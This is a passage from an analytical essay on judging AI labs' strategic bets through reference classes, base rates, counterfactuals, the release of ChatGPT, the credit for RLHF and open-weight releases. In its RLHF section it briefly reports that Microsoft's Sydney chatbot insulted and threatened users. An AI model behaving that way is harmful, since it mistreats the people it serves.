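Governments also make huge technological bets that take years to produce results. In *The Technology Pork Barrel*, Cohen, Noll and Banks studied six US programmes: the supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels. The economists found that only the satellites were worth their cost, according to Michaud's interview *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*. That is a success rate of one in six, or 17%, close to historians' estimate of about 15% for DARPA's projects.

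With only six programmes, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 64%, even if they were a random sample. They weren't, because the economists were interested in how politics distorts research spending. Cohen also told Michaud that she considered the solar-cell programme a success, and counting it would double the rate to 33%. Solar power has become far cheaper since then, so the programme might look even better today.

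State programmes resemble AI labs in their size and technical ambition, and cost-benefit analysis comes closer to measuring the public good than an investor's return does. But politicians can keep a failing programme going because it brings jobs to their districts. AI labs have to keep persuading investors and customers, which should end some bad bets sooner. The same pressure may also push labs to release products too early.

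A corporate research lab is the natural comparison for Google DeepMind, because DeepMind doesn't have to raise its own money. No reliable success rate seems to exist for such labs, perhaps because companies have little reason to list the projects they drop. Famous examples can't supply one. Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto developed much of the modern personal computer in the 1970s, a technical success but largely a commercial failure, since other companies made most of the money from it. Google's invention of the transformer looked similar for a while, when OpenAI was profiting most visibly from it.

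### Early leaders in new industries

In January 2026, Smith's *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?* compared OpenAI with early leaders that later lost, including Yahoo on the internet, BlackBerry and Nokia in smartphones, and Studebaker in cars. OpenAI's growth has since stalled, so his warning was timely. But he chose these companies because they had lost. A list of early leaders that stayed ahead could include Amazon, which still dominates online retail in the United States. Smith's examples show that an early lead can disappear, which is all he claimed, but they don't show how often that happens.

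More than 500 companies entered the American car industry in its first few decades, and by the 1930s three of them sold most of the country's cars. As a rough figure, fewer than 1% of entrants reached the top. That rate covers everyone who tried, and an early leader presumably had better odds. Some early leaders are also hard to classify as successes or failures. Oldsmobile was America's best-selling car in the early 1900s, and then General Motors bought the company and kept the name for almost a century.

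Whether Britain's railway boom of the 1840s succeeded depends on whose results we count. Companies never built about a third of the railways that Parliament approved during the boom, and many shareholders lost heavily on the lines that did open. But passengers and manufacturers got a national network. Someone who cites the railways to defend today's spending on AI should say whether they expect it to benefit investors, users or both.

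Unlike all these early leaders, AI labs use their own products to develop the next ones, so being ahead might help a lab extend its lead more than it did in cars or railways. If so, comparing labs with those industries would lead us to underestimate a current leader's chances. But every leading lab is doing this, and a technique that helps the leader may also help its rivals catch up.

### How far the choice matters

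Suppose we have some evidence about a lab, such as a promising early model, that is five times likelier if its bet will succeed than if it will fail. Bayes' theorem then takes a simple form if we use odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

odds after the evidence = 5 × odds before the evidence

With a base rate of 5%, the odds before the evidence are 5 to 95. Multiplying by five gives 25 to 95, so the chance of success is 25/120, or about 21%.

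| Base rate | A class with roughly this rate | Chance after the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Start-ups that return 50 times the investment | 5% |
| 5% | Start-ups that return at least 5 or 10 times the investment | 21% |
| 20% | State programmes that are worth their cost | 56% |

Three people could agree about everything they have seen of a lab and still disagree this much about its prospects. To reach 56%, someone who started at 1% would need evidence about 124 times as likely if the lab succeeds as if it fails. More evidence narrows the gap in relative terms. A second independent piece, as strong as the first, would raise the three estimates to 20%, 57% and 86%.

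Evidence this strong may be rare. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at a successful venture firm had given each company when they first invested in it. The scores had a correlation of only 0.1 with eventual returns, and the biggest winners' scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of the failures. But a reader of Daniel and Todd's article pointed to a Canadian programme that rates inventions for a small fee. Among inventions it rated highest, 55% succeeded commercially, compared with none of those it rated lowest.

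These findings are compatible because the Canadian programme rated whatever people sent in, while the venture partners scored companies they had already decided to back. Experts can probably recognise a hopeless case but struggle to rank the promising ones. If we compare a lab with companies that raised venture capital, the base rate already reflects investors' approval, so treating that approval as a reason to expect the lab to do better would count the same evidence twice.

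### Choosing the class that suits the conclusion

Since the choice makes so much difference, people who already have an opinion about AI can usually find a reference class to support it. A sceptic compares the labs with the dotcom companies that collapsed in 2000, and an enthusiast compares them with the companies that brought electricity to homes. People in these debates call the exchange "reference class tennis".

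In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how suddenly advanced AI would transform the world. Hanson relied on the record of earlier jumps in economic growth, such as those that followed the spread of farming and industry. Yudkowsky replied that the outside view, which predicts a new case from similar past ones, is reliable only when the same causes are at work in both, as when a student uses past essays to predict how long the next will take. He thought machines that could improve themselves would break the pattern. His condition is sensible, but people can disagree as much about which causes matter as about which past cases to use.

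The complaint about "reference class tennis" is a good reason to distrust a single comparison, particularly one offered by someone with a stake in the answer. Comparisons are still worth making, because a forecaster who relies on the inside view also has plenty of room to choose convenient details. One remedy is to use several reference classes. If we can't decide between base rates of 1%, 5% and 20%, and weight them equally, the average is 8.7%. Evidence that is five times likelier under success than under failure then raises the chance of success to 32%. Applying the same evidence to each base rate separately gives a range of 5% to 56%, which is worth reporting too so that readers can see how much depends on the weights.

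Forecasters should also choose the comparison classes, and define success, before they know the result. Otherwise someone can compare a lab with start-ups while it is struggling and with Google once it succeeds. Labs that are raising money shouldn't choose the classes, because they have an obvious reason to exaggerate. Having independent people choose them would help. Flyvbjerg distinguishes honest optimism from deliberate exaggeration by people competing for money, and he expects his method to do little about exaggeration unless somebody holds the forecasters to account. Kahneman was more hopeful, telling Park that the outside view could reduce both problems as long as independent agencies did the checking.

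Finally, a class should include only members that someone could have identified in advance. People with unpopular plans often compare themselves with the Wright brothers, two bicycle makers who flew in December 1903 after many experts had dismissed the idea. "People like the Wright brothers" usually means people who were doubted and turned out to be right, so everyone in that class succeeds by definition. Before that flight, an observer could have listed only the people who were trying to build a powered aircraft. One of them was Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, who had $50,000 from the US War Department and whose machine fell into the Potomac River nine days before the Wrights flew.

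Narrowing the class is fair if it relies on something that was visible at the time. The Wrights had made hundreds of controlled glides by the end of 1902, which set them apart from Langley. But Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides in Germany before dying in a crash in 1896, so even the class of experienced glider pilots contains failures. An investor may similarly compare an AI lab with companies that already had a working product and fast-growing sales, but must then include the ones that later collapsed.

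### The objection that AI has no precedent

Some people reject all these comparisons because nothing like advanced AI has existed before. Flyvbjerg partly agrees, writing that the outside view may miss outcomes more extreme than anything in the historical record, and that a suitable reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. For example, a forecast based on ordinary start-ups would have given Anthropic almost no chance of growing tenfold a year. That growth is a little less surprising given that many labs were trying and we noticed the one that managed it.

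However, the lack of a precedent is a reason for uncertainty, not for optimism. If no past case is relevant, past successes can't support a lab's plan any more than past failures can count against it. Besides, much of the plan isn't new. Labs borrow money, put up buildings, install computers and promise to finish by a certain date, and there are long records of how such work turns out. Under the British guidance that Flyvbjerg reproduces, planners should add between 10% and 200% to the estimated cost of a new IT system, depending on the project. A lab's forecast of its construction costs deserves a similar upward adjustment, whatever its models can eventually do.

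A bolder version of the objection is that the prize, AGI, is unlike any other. When Smith raised concerns about OpenAI's costs and competition with current and former employees, they told him that none of it mattered, because OpenAI would reach AGI first. He calls this Pascal's Wager, after the argument that an infinite reward justifies believing in God however small the chance that he exists. Smith doubts that AGI would arrive suddenly enough to settle the competition overnight.

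Even if he is wrong about that, a bigger prize doesn't improve anyone's chance of winning it, and here we can work out a base rate without any history. Only one lab can be first, so if five are racing, their chances of winning can't average more than 20%. A lab that puts its own chance at 60% has to believe the other four have at most 40% between them. An investor could ask all five labs to estimate their own chances and see whether the answers add up to more than 100%.

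## What would have happened otherwise

When several labs race for one prize, the winner may change less than its victory suggests. If the runner-up was a month behind, the public got the prize a month sooner. To judge what a strategic bet achieved, we therefore need its counterfactual, which is what would have happened had the choice been different:

difference made = actual outcome − outcome had the choice gone the other way

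People often compare the result of a bet with the situation before the choice, instead of with what would have happened otherwise. They then credit the winner with everything that happened afterwards, including whatever rivals were about to do.

Suppose a lab makes a discovery worth $12 billion a year to the public, or $120 billion over ten years. If a rival would have made it three months later, the lab's work added only three months of benefit, or $3 billion. If the rival was a week behind, the difference is close to zero, however famous the discovery. But the rival's progress is usually uncertain, and a small chance of a long delay can add a lot to the average. With an 80% chance that the rival was three months behind and a 20% chance that it was five years behind, the average difference is 0.8 × $3 billion + 0.2 × $60 billion = $14.4 billion, of which $12 billion comes from the less likely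 case.

The lab's owners would calculate the benefit differently, because being first may bring them sales that would otherwise have gone to the rival. A choice can therefore matter enormously to a company even if it makes very little difference to everyone else.

### Testing claims about a past that never happened

Nobody can observe what would have happened if a lab had chosen differently. Fearon points out in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that scholars with few cases to compare routinely imagine a case in which the supposed cause was absent, although it is unclear how well this method works. In 1996, the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six tests for counterfactual claims, which Virmajoki (2020) discusses in *Squeezing Water out of Stones*. Claims about ChatGPT can illustrate how to fail each test.

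| Test | What it requires | A claim that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Say exactly what changes and what it affects | "Without ChatGPT, AI would be different" |
| Logical consistency | The reasoning must not undermine the imagined change | "OpenAI thought chatbots too unreliable to release, as everyone did, so Google would have released one" |
| Small change | Alter as few known facts as possible | "Suppose nobody had invented the transformer" |
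| Fit with theory | Agree with well-established theory | "Google would have ignored a threat to its main source of income" |
| Fit with statistics | Agree with known frequencies | "Any lab with a working chatbot would have released it at once" |
| Checkable implications | Predict something else that we can observe | "Somebody would have done it eventually" |

Logical consistency is easy to violate without noticing. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that without railways the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the 19th century, partly on the grounds that Americans would have invented the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that if inventors respond to need so readily that cars arrive 50 years early, they should have invented railways too. Virmajoki thinks we can avoid this problem by changing one thing and leaving our theories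 alone, as when we ask what would have happened had a car hit a wall at 40 km/h instead of 100. That works when we only want to know the effect of the change, but it doesn't help someone who needs rivals to behave differently from the lab for no stated reason.

What would have happened without something can also depend on why it is missing. Virmajoki asks what he would have eaten had there been no oatmeal in his kitchen. If his children had finished it, he would have eaten bread, but if he had not gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either. Similarly, a history in which OpenAI held back ChatGPT to wait for a better model would be very different from one in which OpenAI never existed.

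Even with these tests, Tetlock and Belkin worried that members of each school of thought could produce counterfactuals that suited their own views. Virmajoki responds by mapping several possible histories instead of defending one.

### When several teams find the same thing

In 1876 Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on the same day. Multiple discovery, in which several people reach the same result independently, is some of the best evidence that the result would have been found anyway.

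This evidence can be strong. Suppose a result was equally likely to be easy, so that another team would take about a year on average to find it, or hard, so that it would take about 20 years. The chance that another team finds it within six months is 39% if it was easy and 2.5% if it was hard. A second discovery within six months therefore raises the chance that it was easy from 50% to 94%. But this assumes that the teams worked independently. If one got the idea from the other, the second discovery is much weaker evidence that the result was easy.

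Lists of multiple discoveries can make progress look more inevitable than it is, because they leave out results that nobody else was close to. They can also make it look less inevitable, because a team that reads the answer in a journal usually stops looking for it, so many second discoveries never happen.

Several groups seem to have discovered scaling laws independently. Researchers at Bell Labs were already extrapolating from small training runs to larger ones in 1993. In September 2019, *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* showed how to predict a model's error from both its size and the amount of data. Four months later, OpenAI published its scaling-law paper, by Kaplan and colleagues, which used a similar formula.

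The teams were not independent, though. Both papers cite work from Baidu, the Chinese search company. Dario Amodei, who later guided OpenAI's scaling-law research, told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he noticed the effect of scale very early, while working on speech recognition at Baidu from late 2014. Even so, at least two groups had a version of the formula by January 2020, so somebody would very likely have published it around then without OpenAI. But Baidu's history suggests that nobody else would have staked a company on it.

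### Baidu's paper on predictable scaling

In December 2017 Hestness, Narang and colleagues, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, reported experiments that had used about 50 years of GPU time. They took leading models in four fields and trained them on larger and larger slices of data, each roughly twice the size of the last. For each slice they searched for the model size that worked best, then measured its error on examples it had not seen. Over a wide range, the results followed

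error ∝ data^b

where b is a negative number that depends on the task.

| Task | b | Error remaining after ten times as much data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 86% |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 81% |
| Translation | −0.128 | 74% |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% |
| Image classification | −0.309 | 49% |

The tasks use different measures of error, so they can only be compared roughly. Better model designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. Hestness and colleagues therefore called scaling a "lower-risk complement" to the search for new designs, which they thought often depended on "unreliable epiphany". They added that developers could use the curves to decide whether to pay for more data or compute. OpenAI's founders needed a similar case for investment in 2017 but did not have one.

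Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI went further than Baidu by measuring the effect of compute directly. They also studied the transformer rather than the older designs Baidu had used for language, and covered a far wider range of scales than the two or three orders of magnitude in most of Baidu's experiments.

The two teams also disagreed about how much more training text a larger model needs. For a model eight times larger, Baidu's figures for predicting words imply about 20 times as much text, while Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended only about five times as much. DeepMind's Chinchilla work later suggested about eight times. The three teams were studying slightly different questions, but it seems that Baidu's estimate was too high and OpenAI's too low, so OpenAI did not get ahead by having the more accurate formula.

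Baidu's troubles can't fully explain why it did not lead. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025) blames turf battles at the company, followed by interference from China and an exodus of talent. But the article puts the break-up around the time of OpenAI's founding in 2015, and Baidu's researchers published their paper two years later. Every other lab could also read the paper, and hardly any acted on it, so we need a reason that also applies to labs without Baidu's internal quarrels.

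One likely reason is that language looked like a poor investment. By Baidu's figures, halving a word-prediction model's error would take about 36,000 times as much text, while halving an image classifier's error would take about nine times as many images. Hestness and colleagues warned that language models would need much more data to improve significantly. Their paper gave no reason to expect that small reductions in error would let a model write stories or answer questions.

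Large bets also need someone willing to pay for them. A Chinese AI researcher told the journalist Karen Hao that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for such a project without a clear account of what it would produce. Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, soon after ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025), so it could evidently build one once the demand was obvious.

In *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past*, Andrew Ng, who had led Baidu's AI team, calls the team's result a precursor to OpenAI's scaling laws. He recalls that Yoshua Bengio advised him around 2008 not to bet on scaling. Ng concludes that people should follow their convictions, especially when they have data to support them. Baidu's researchers had plenty of data, but other companies got most of the benefit.

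### ChatGPT and the chatbots nobody released

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. A million signed up in five days, and the bank UBS estimated that 100 million people used it in January.

*What the AI Insiders Knew (and When They Knew It)* (Andrews, 2026) argues that people inside the leading companies knew years before everyone else that scaling would work. They may have, but the employees' guesses show that they did not foresee how the public would respond to a chatbot. Releasing ChatGPT was hardly a strategic bet, since it cost little by OpenAI's standards and the company could have taken the site down. It was a sensible experiment, and its enormous success is poor evidence of foresight.

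Google had announced LaMDA, a language model for conversation, in May 2021. The largest version had 137 billion parameters, and Google's researchers had trained it further on answers that people had rated for quality and safety. From August 2022, Google let small groups try LaMDA in a few restricted demonstrations but did not offer a general chatbot.

Google had reasons to hold back. LaMDA sometimes made things up, and people expect a search company to get facts right. In December 2022, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI research, Jeff Dean, told employees that the company had more reputation to lose than a start-up. Search advertising also brought in more than half of Google's revenue, and a chatbot might give people less reason to search.

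These fears were reasonable. Two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta put Galactica, a model for scientific writing, online and withdrew it within three days because it produced convincing nonsense. In February 2023, an advertisement for Google's chatbot, Bard, contained a mistake about a telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of market value in a day.

By then Google's managers had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. They opened Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA, to its first public users on 21 March 2023, 16 weeks after ChatGPT's release. So the technology was nearly ready, and Google had mainly lacked the decision to release it.

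Everything rivals did after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 was partly a reaction to it, so what they did before the release is better evidence of what they would have done without ChatGPT.

| Company | Before ChatGPT | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Google | LaMDA, in restricted demonstrations | Opened Bard in March 2023 |
| Anthropic | An early Claude, trained in 2022 but not released | Released Claude in March 2023 |
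| Meta | BlenderBot 3, open to the US public from August 2022 | Set up a new group for AI products in February 2023 |
| Character.AI | Invented characters, open to the public from September 2022 | Raised $150 million in March 2023 |
| Microsoft | A search chatbot in development, using an early GPT-4 | Opened it to testers in February 2023 |

If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT and had waited for GPT-4, the delay would probably have been short. Andrews notes that outside experts had been testing GPT-4 since August 2022, and OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. Microsoft's search chatbot might have arrived even sooner. But ChatGPT's success may have sped up both products, so without it they might have come later.

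**Release by someone else within a year** is less certain than the table suggests. Google and Anthropic had chosen to hold back, and their reasons would still have applied if OpenAI had held back too. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it was releasing Claude now that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Without ChatGPT, that gap would have been wider.

Google would probably not have released LaMDA just because it was ready, judging by how it handled its image generator, Imagen. It announced Imagen in May 2022. Rivals opened their image generators to everyone in August and September, but by the end of November Google had offered only a restricted demonstration. Meta and Character.AI were less cautious, but their chatbots had attracted far less attention than ChatGPT did, so a free chat page alone was not enough to cause a sensation. Microsoft was the company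 most likely to have produced a comparable hit within a year, and it depended on OpenAI's model.

If OpenAI had never existed, the delay could have been years. Hao concluded that even in Silicon Valley, no other company or investor put money into scaling without reservation until after ChatGPT. It is easier to argue that rivals would have developed the technology anyway than that they would have spent billions on it or released it to the public.

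**A slower release.** OpenAI could have let people into ChatGPT gradually from a waiting list. It had published GPT-2 in stages over nine months and at first restricted GPT-3 to selected developers. After GPT-3, researchers at Google and Meta asked for more compute for language models, but their leaders did not make this a priority until ChatGPT came out. A restricted release can evidently impress specialists without alarming chief executives. ChatGPT was better and much easier to use than GPT-3, so word of it would have spread faster. I think a slower release would have delayed rivals' reactions by some months and the technology itself hardly at all.

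### Did training from human feedback speed up AI?

Part of the credit or blame for ChatGPT may belong to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which they will prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly.

Paul Christiano helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, hoping to make AI safer. Two months after ChatGPT's release, some people in AI safety thought his work had helped start a dangerous race. Christiano (2023) defended it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, arguing that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other developers would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more useful.

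A critic commented on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic added that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own version except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. The critic valued ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and attributed at least half of that to RLHF.

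Christiano thought the $10 billion figure was totally unreasonable. He wrote that ChatGPT had caused a stir because people underestimated language models, and that they would have realized this by GPT-4 at the latest. He wanted to ask how many dollars of investment had come sooner, and how much sooner.

The gap narrowed once they compared definitions. The critic was counting all investment in AI, which they put at $200–500 billion for 2023, so $10 billion was 2–5% of the total, a figure Christiano could accept. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because more of this money would go directly towards AGI and partly because Google and Microsoft were now racing.

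Christiano had also objected that if every important event got this much credit, the total would exceed all the variation in AI investment. But separate effects don't have to add up to the total. If ChatGPT needed both a strong language model and RLHF, removing either would have prevented it, so each made the full difference. Independent influences also partly cancel out, as came up in the discussion. A hundred of them, each moving investment up or down by $10 billion, produce a typical variation of only $100 billion.

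Commenters offered several pieces of evidence on RLHF itself:

- OpenAI had sold two versions of its model before ChatGPT, one trained on highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them. But another participant in the discussion pointed out that OpenAI might also have used different data.
- Microsoft's search chatbot, which called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some users in February 2023. The critic took this as a sign of what happens without RLHF, but was relying on a guess about how Microsoft had trained it.
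- One commenter thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was free and had a convenient chat page. Another had tested the earlier model in conversation and found ChatGPT clearly better on its first day.

DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022. One of Sparrow's senior researchers, Geoffrey Irving, had come from OpenAI's safety team, so it isn't quite the independent case the critic was asking for. LaMDA is better evidence for Christiano's view, because Google had improved it with human ratings but without reinforcement learning. Other developers would probably have found a way to make chatbots polite and useful, though perhaps not by November 2022.

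Harms and benefits also need to be judged against the same counterfactual. In this dispute, one commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference to safety either. Christiano answered that doing things sooner and in a different way matters. He is right, but the same reasoning applies to any harm from starting a race sooner.

Neither estimate in weeks is easy to test, since nobody knows when AGI would otherwise arrive. Christiano was defending his own work and the critic had argued against it for years, so their agreement that the effect was weeks or months, not years, is more informative than either figure.

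### The options labs turn down

Google could compare LaMDA with ChatGPT only because OpenAI took the option Google had declined. A lab usually learns how the projects it chose turned out, but not how the ones it rejected would have. *Learning from Omission Errors*, a manuscript on a series of experiments, notes that managers often have no record of the projects they turned down.

In the experiments, people repeatedly accepted or rejected products whose features recurred, so they could learn which features were profitable. Some saw only the results of the products they accepted, and showed no sign of learning from the good ones they rejected. Others also saw what the rejected products would have earned. They learned from rejecting good products, but tended to learn less from accepting bad ones, apparently because people can take in only so much information.

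Another group could learn about rejected products only by watching a competitor. Participants who were ahead of the competitor tended to learn from the opportunities they had missed, while those who were behind tended to learn only from their own bad choices and so made less use of what they saw the competitor do.

Google was behind in public chatbots in December 2022 and learned from its rival very quickly, which doesn't fit this pattern. But ChatGPT was very hard to ignore, and choosing imaginary products is much simpler than running a company. The finding may apply better to less dramatic choices, such as when a lab drops a research direction and a rival quietly makes it work.

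Rivals' choices are also an incomplete record of how a lab's rejected options would have turned out. ChatGPT's success doesn't prove that Google would have succeeded with LaMDA in 2021, since LaMDA was a weaker model and Google had more to lose than OpenAI. And if every lab rejects an option, nobody finds out whether it would have worked. Before a lab knows how its chosen option turns out, it could at least write down the serious alternatives, why it rejected them and what it expected from each.

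The investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners publishes an "anti-portfolio" of companies it declined to back and later regretted missing. To judge whether Bessemer was too cautious, we would also need to see the companies it was right to turn down, which the list omits.

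## Open releases and whose success counts

We would need to know what a lab wanted to judge whether it chose well, even if we had a full record of the options it turned down. A lab's goals are often unclear when it releases an open-weight model. It earns little directly from a model anyone can download, so revenue is a poor measure of success, and developers have given at least five other reasons for releasing their models.

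| Aim | What would count as success | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | People and companies build on the model and keep using it | Download counts, which automated systems inflate |
| Talent | Good researchers join or stay because of the releases | A famous team, which high pay can also attract |
| Weakening rivals | Rivals sell less, or charge less, than they otherwise would have | Falling prices, which cheaper computing also causes |
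| Shared science | Outsiders make discoveries that required the weights or training data | Papers that only mention the model |
| Spreading power | Fewer people depend on a handful of companies | A long list of open models that few people can afford to run |

These aims can conflict. If a competitor builds a better product on a lab's open model, the release has helped shared science but also strengthened a rival. A lab with five aims will nearly always meet at least one, and can then claim success. It is fairer to judge a lab by the aims it stated when it released the model, and to assess separately how the release affected everyone else.

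### Meta's changing reasons

GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* says that Meta felt left behind by ChatGPT in early 2023. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed releasing its language model, Llama, openly. Meta's lawyers warned that criminals and foreign adversaries might use it, which could cause trouble with regulators. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, sided with LeCun, partly to attract talent and attention. Meta gave the first Llama to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody leaked the weights within about a week. In July, Meta released Llama 2 for most commercial uses.

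By July 2024 Zuckerberg had a fuller argument for releasing Llama openly. He wanted it to become a standard, as Linux had among operating systems, and he didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed model. Meta didn't make its money selling access to models, so he thought it could afford to give them away. He also predicted that Llama would become the "most advanced in the industry" starting in 2025. Newsio's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025) notes that he mentioned Llama only once on Meta's October 2025 earnings call.

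The reason was Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) describes the model as widely panned. Meta later admitted that it had used specialised, unreleased versions to raise the model's published test scores. It had also announced a much larger version, Behemoth. According to a *New York Times* report summarised by Analytics India Magazine, Meta finished training Behemoth but held it back because it performed poorly in internal tests.

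In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI lab. Wang apparently preferred closed models, according to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly working on a new AI model called 'Avocado'*. Zuckerberg was now saying that Meta would not "open source everything that we do". The lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Meta did not release the weights and offered the model only in its own products and to a few partners, though it said it hoped to open later versions.

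It did so within months. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small open model, along with a 6,500-word essay by Zuckerberg. According to Nolan (2026), Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that the United States needs open models to compete with China's. On 15 October Meta released a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents it as part of the freedom to run advanced models anywhere, including at home. Running it at home takes two Apple computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, which few households own. Several hosting companies also offer it, so customers don't have to depend on Meta.

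Meta's success with Llama depends heavily on which of these aims we use:

- **Adoption** was high. Meta counted a billion downloads by March 2025, though nobody knows how many people that represents.
- **Talent** looks poor. *Business Insider* found in May 2025 that only three of the 14 authors of the first Llama paper still worked at Meta. Soon afterwards the company was offering researchers pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars.
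- **Weakening rivals** may have backfired. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, built some of its smaller models on Llama, and The Next Web (2026) lists the help that Llama gave a competitor among the disadvantages of Meta's open approach.

Llama 4's failure is weak evidence about whether releasing the weights was wise, because Meta would have had a disappointing model even if it had kept them private. Muse Spark's better reception doesn't show that keeping weights private was the right choice either, since the new model also had a new team, new methods and far more money behind it.

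Meta now releases both open and closed models. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models, calls Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by some margin. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) thinks it is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. Meta had already released version 1.3, and days earlier it had announced a more capable closed family, Muse Wonder. The open model's licence also requires any company with revenue above $20 million a month to make a separate agreement. Giving away an older model on these terms is a much smaller bet than giving away the best one, and its success would be weaker evidence about openness in general.

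### Stability AI, Mistral and DeepSeek

Stability AI, a London start-up, promised AI "by the people, for the people". In August 2022 it released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that could run on a home computer. It had developed the model with academic researchers and another start-up, Runway. Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, said the model cost about $600,000 to train. In October the company raised $101 million at a reported valuation of $1 billion.

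Huge numbers of people used the model, but few paid Stability for it. According to *Forbes*, the company expected to spend $153 million in 2023, including $99 million on compute, against revenue of $11 million. Mostaque resigned in March 2024. In June, new investors put in about $80 million, and suppliers reportedly wrote off more than $100 million of debt. By the end of 2025, the new managers had shifted the company's focus to tools for entertainment businesses, with partners including Electronic Arts and Warner Music.

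Giving its product away doesn't seem to be enough to explain why Stability failed. Midjourney, which kept its image generator closed and charged a subscription, did say it was already profitable in August 2022. But several of Stable Diffusion's inventors went on to found Black Forest Labs, which gives away some models and sells access to its best ones. Investors valued it at $3.25 billion in December 2025, though a valuation doesn't show that a company is profitable. Stable Diffusion's users also kept their copies whatever happened to Stability, so someone who wanted to spread the technology could call the release a triumph, while an early investor in the company would be right to disagree.

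Mistral, which three researchers founded in Paris in April 2023, moved away from full openness sooner. Two of them had helped write the first Llama paper. The founders presented open models as an alternative to an AI oligopoly and released their first one that September with hardly any restrictions. In February 2024 they kept their most capable model closed and agreed to sell it through Microsoft, which invested €15 million. This was a retreat from the founders' early statements, but it seems to have worked commercially, since Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion in September 2025.

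Mistral then released its largest model openly again, in December 2025. The market for open models has become crowded. Mistral announced the successor, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026, but Lambert wrote on the 17th that its weights were still not out and that Meta had meanwhile released a stronger open model. A European government that wants a supplier outside the United States and China may not mind that Mistral is behind, because it only needs Mistral to stay in business and make models that are good enough.

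DeepSeek had less need to please investors, because the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer founded it in 2023 and funded its work. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in July 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only temporary protection, and that openness earns respect and attracts talent. Six months later DeepSeek released R1, an open reasoning model that it said performed as well as ChatGPT at a fraction of the cost. Fortune (2025) relays a report that Meta set up four "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had done it.

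Part of the answer was efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that training V3, the model underneath R1, took about a tenth of the compute of the largest Llama 3. The famous price of $5.6 million covers only V3's final training run, and DeepSeek said that it left out earlier research and experiments. The chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value on 27 January 2025, which looked like severe damage to American AI, but its shares had recovered by June.

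DeepSeek is still among the leading open developers. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) lists its V4-Flash, along with models from Moonshot and Alibaba, as a rival to top American systems. By October, though, Lambert placed at least two other Chinese open models ahead of DeepSeek's newer V4.1 Flash. Liang's prediction about closed models has held up well so far. DeepSeek publishes no accounts, so outsiders can't tell whether it is also a good business.

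### Open projects that few people noticed

All four of these developers are famous, which makes them a poor guide to what usually happens after an open release. In 2024 Osborne, Ding and Kirk examined 348,181 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. More than 70% had no downloads, and 1% accounted for 99% of all downloads. Most of the models were small experiments or modified copies rather than strategic bets, so the figures don't measure how often labs' bets fail.

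Some serious projects are also little known. More than 1,000 researchers worked on BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that covers 46 languages. They trained it on a French public supercomputer and released it in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT. Few people use it today. The software company Databricks spent about $10 million on an open model called DBRX and released it in March 2024, three weeks before Llama 3 overtook it.

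EleutherAI, a group that volunteers started online in 2020, wanted to reproduce GPT-3. It never quite managed that, and its models were never widely used. But in 2023 it released Pythia, a set of 16 models with 154 saved stages of training for each, which researchers have used to study how models learn and when they memorise their training text. The Allen Institute for AI publishes training data and code with its OLMo models to support similar research. Both projects look minor when judged by adoption, but they may have contributed more to shared science than some models with far more users.

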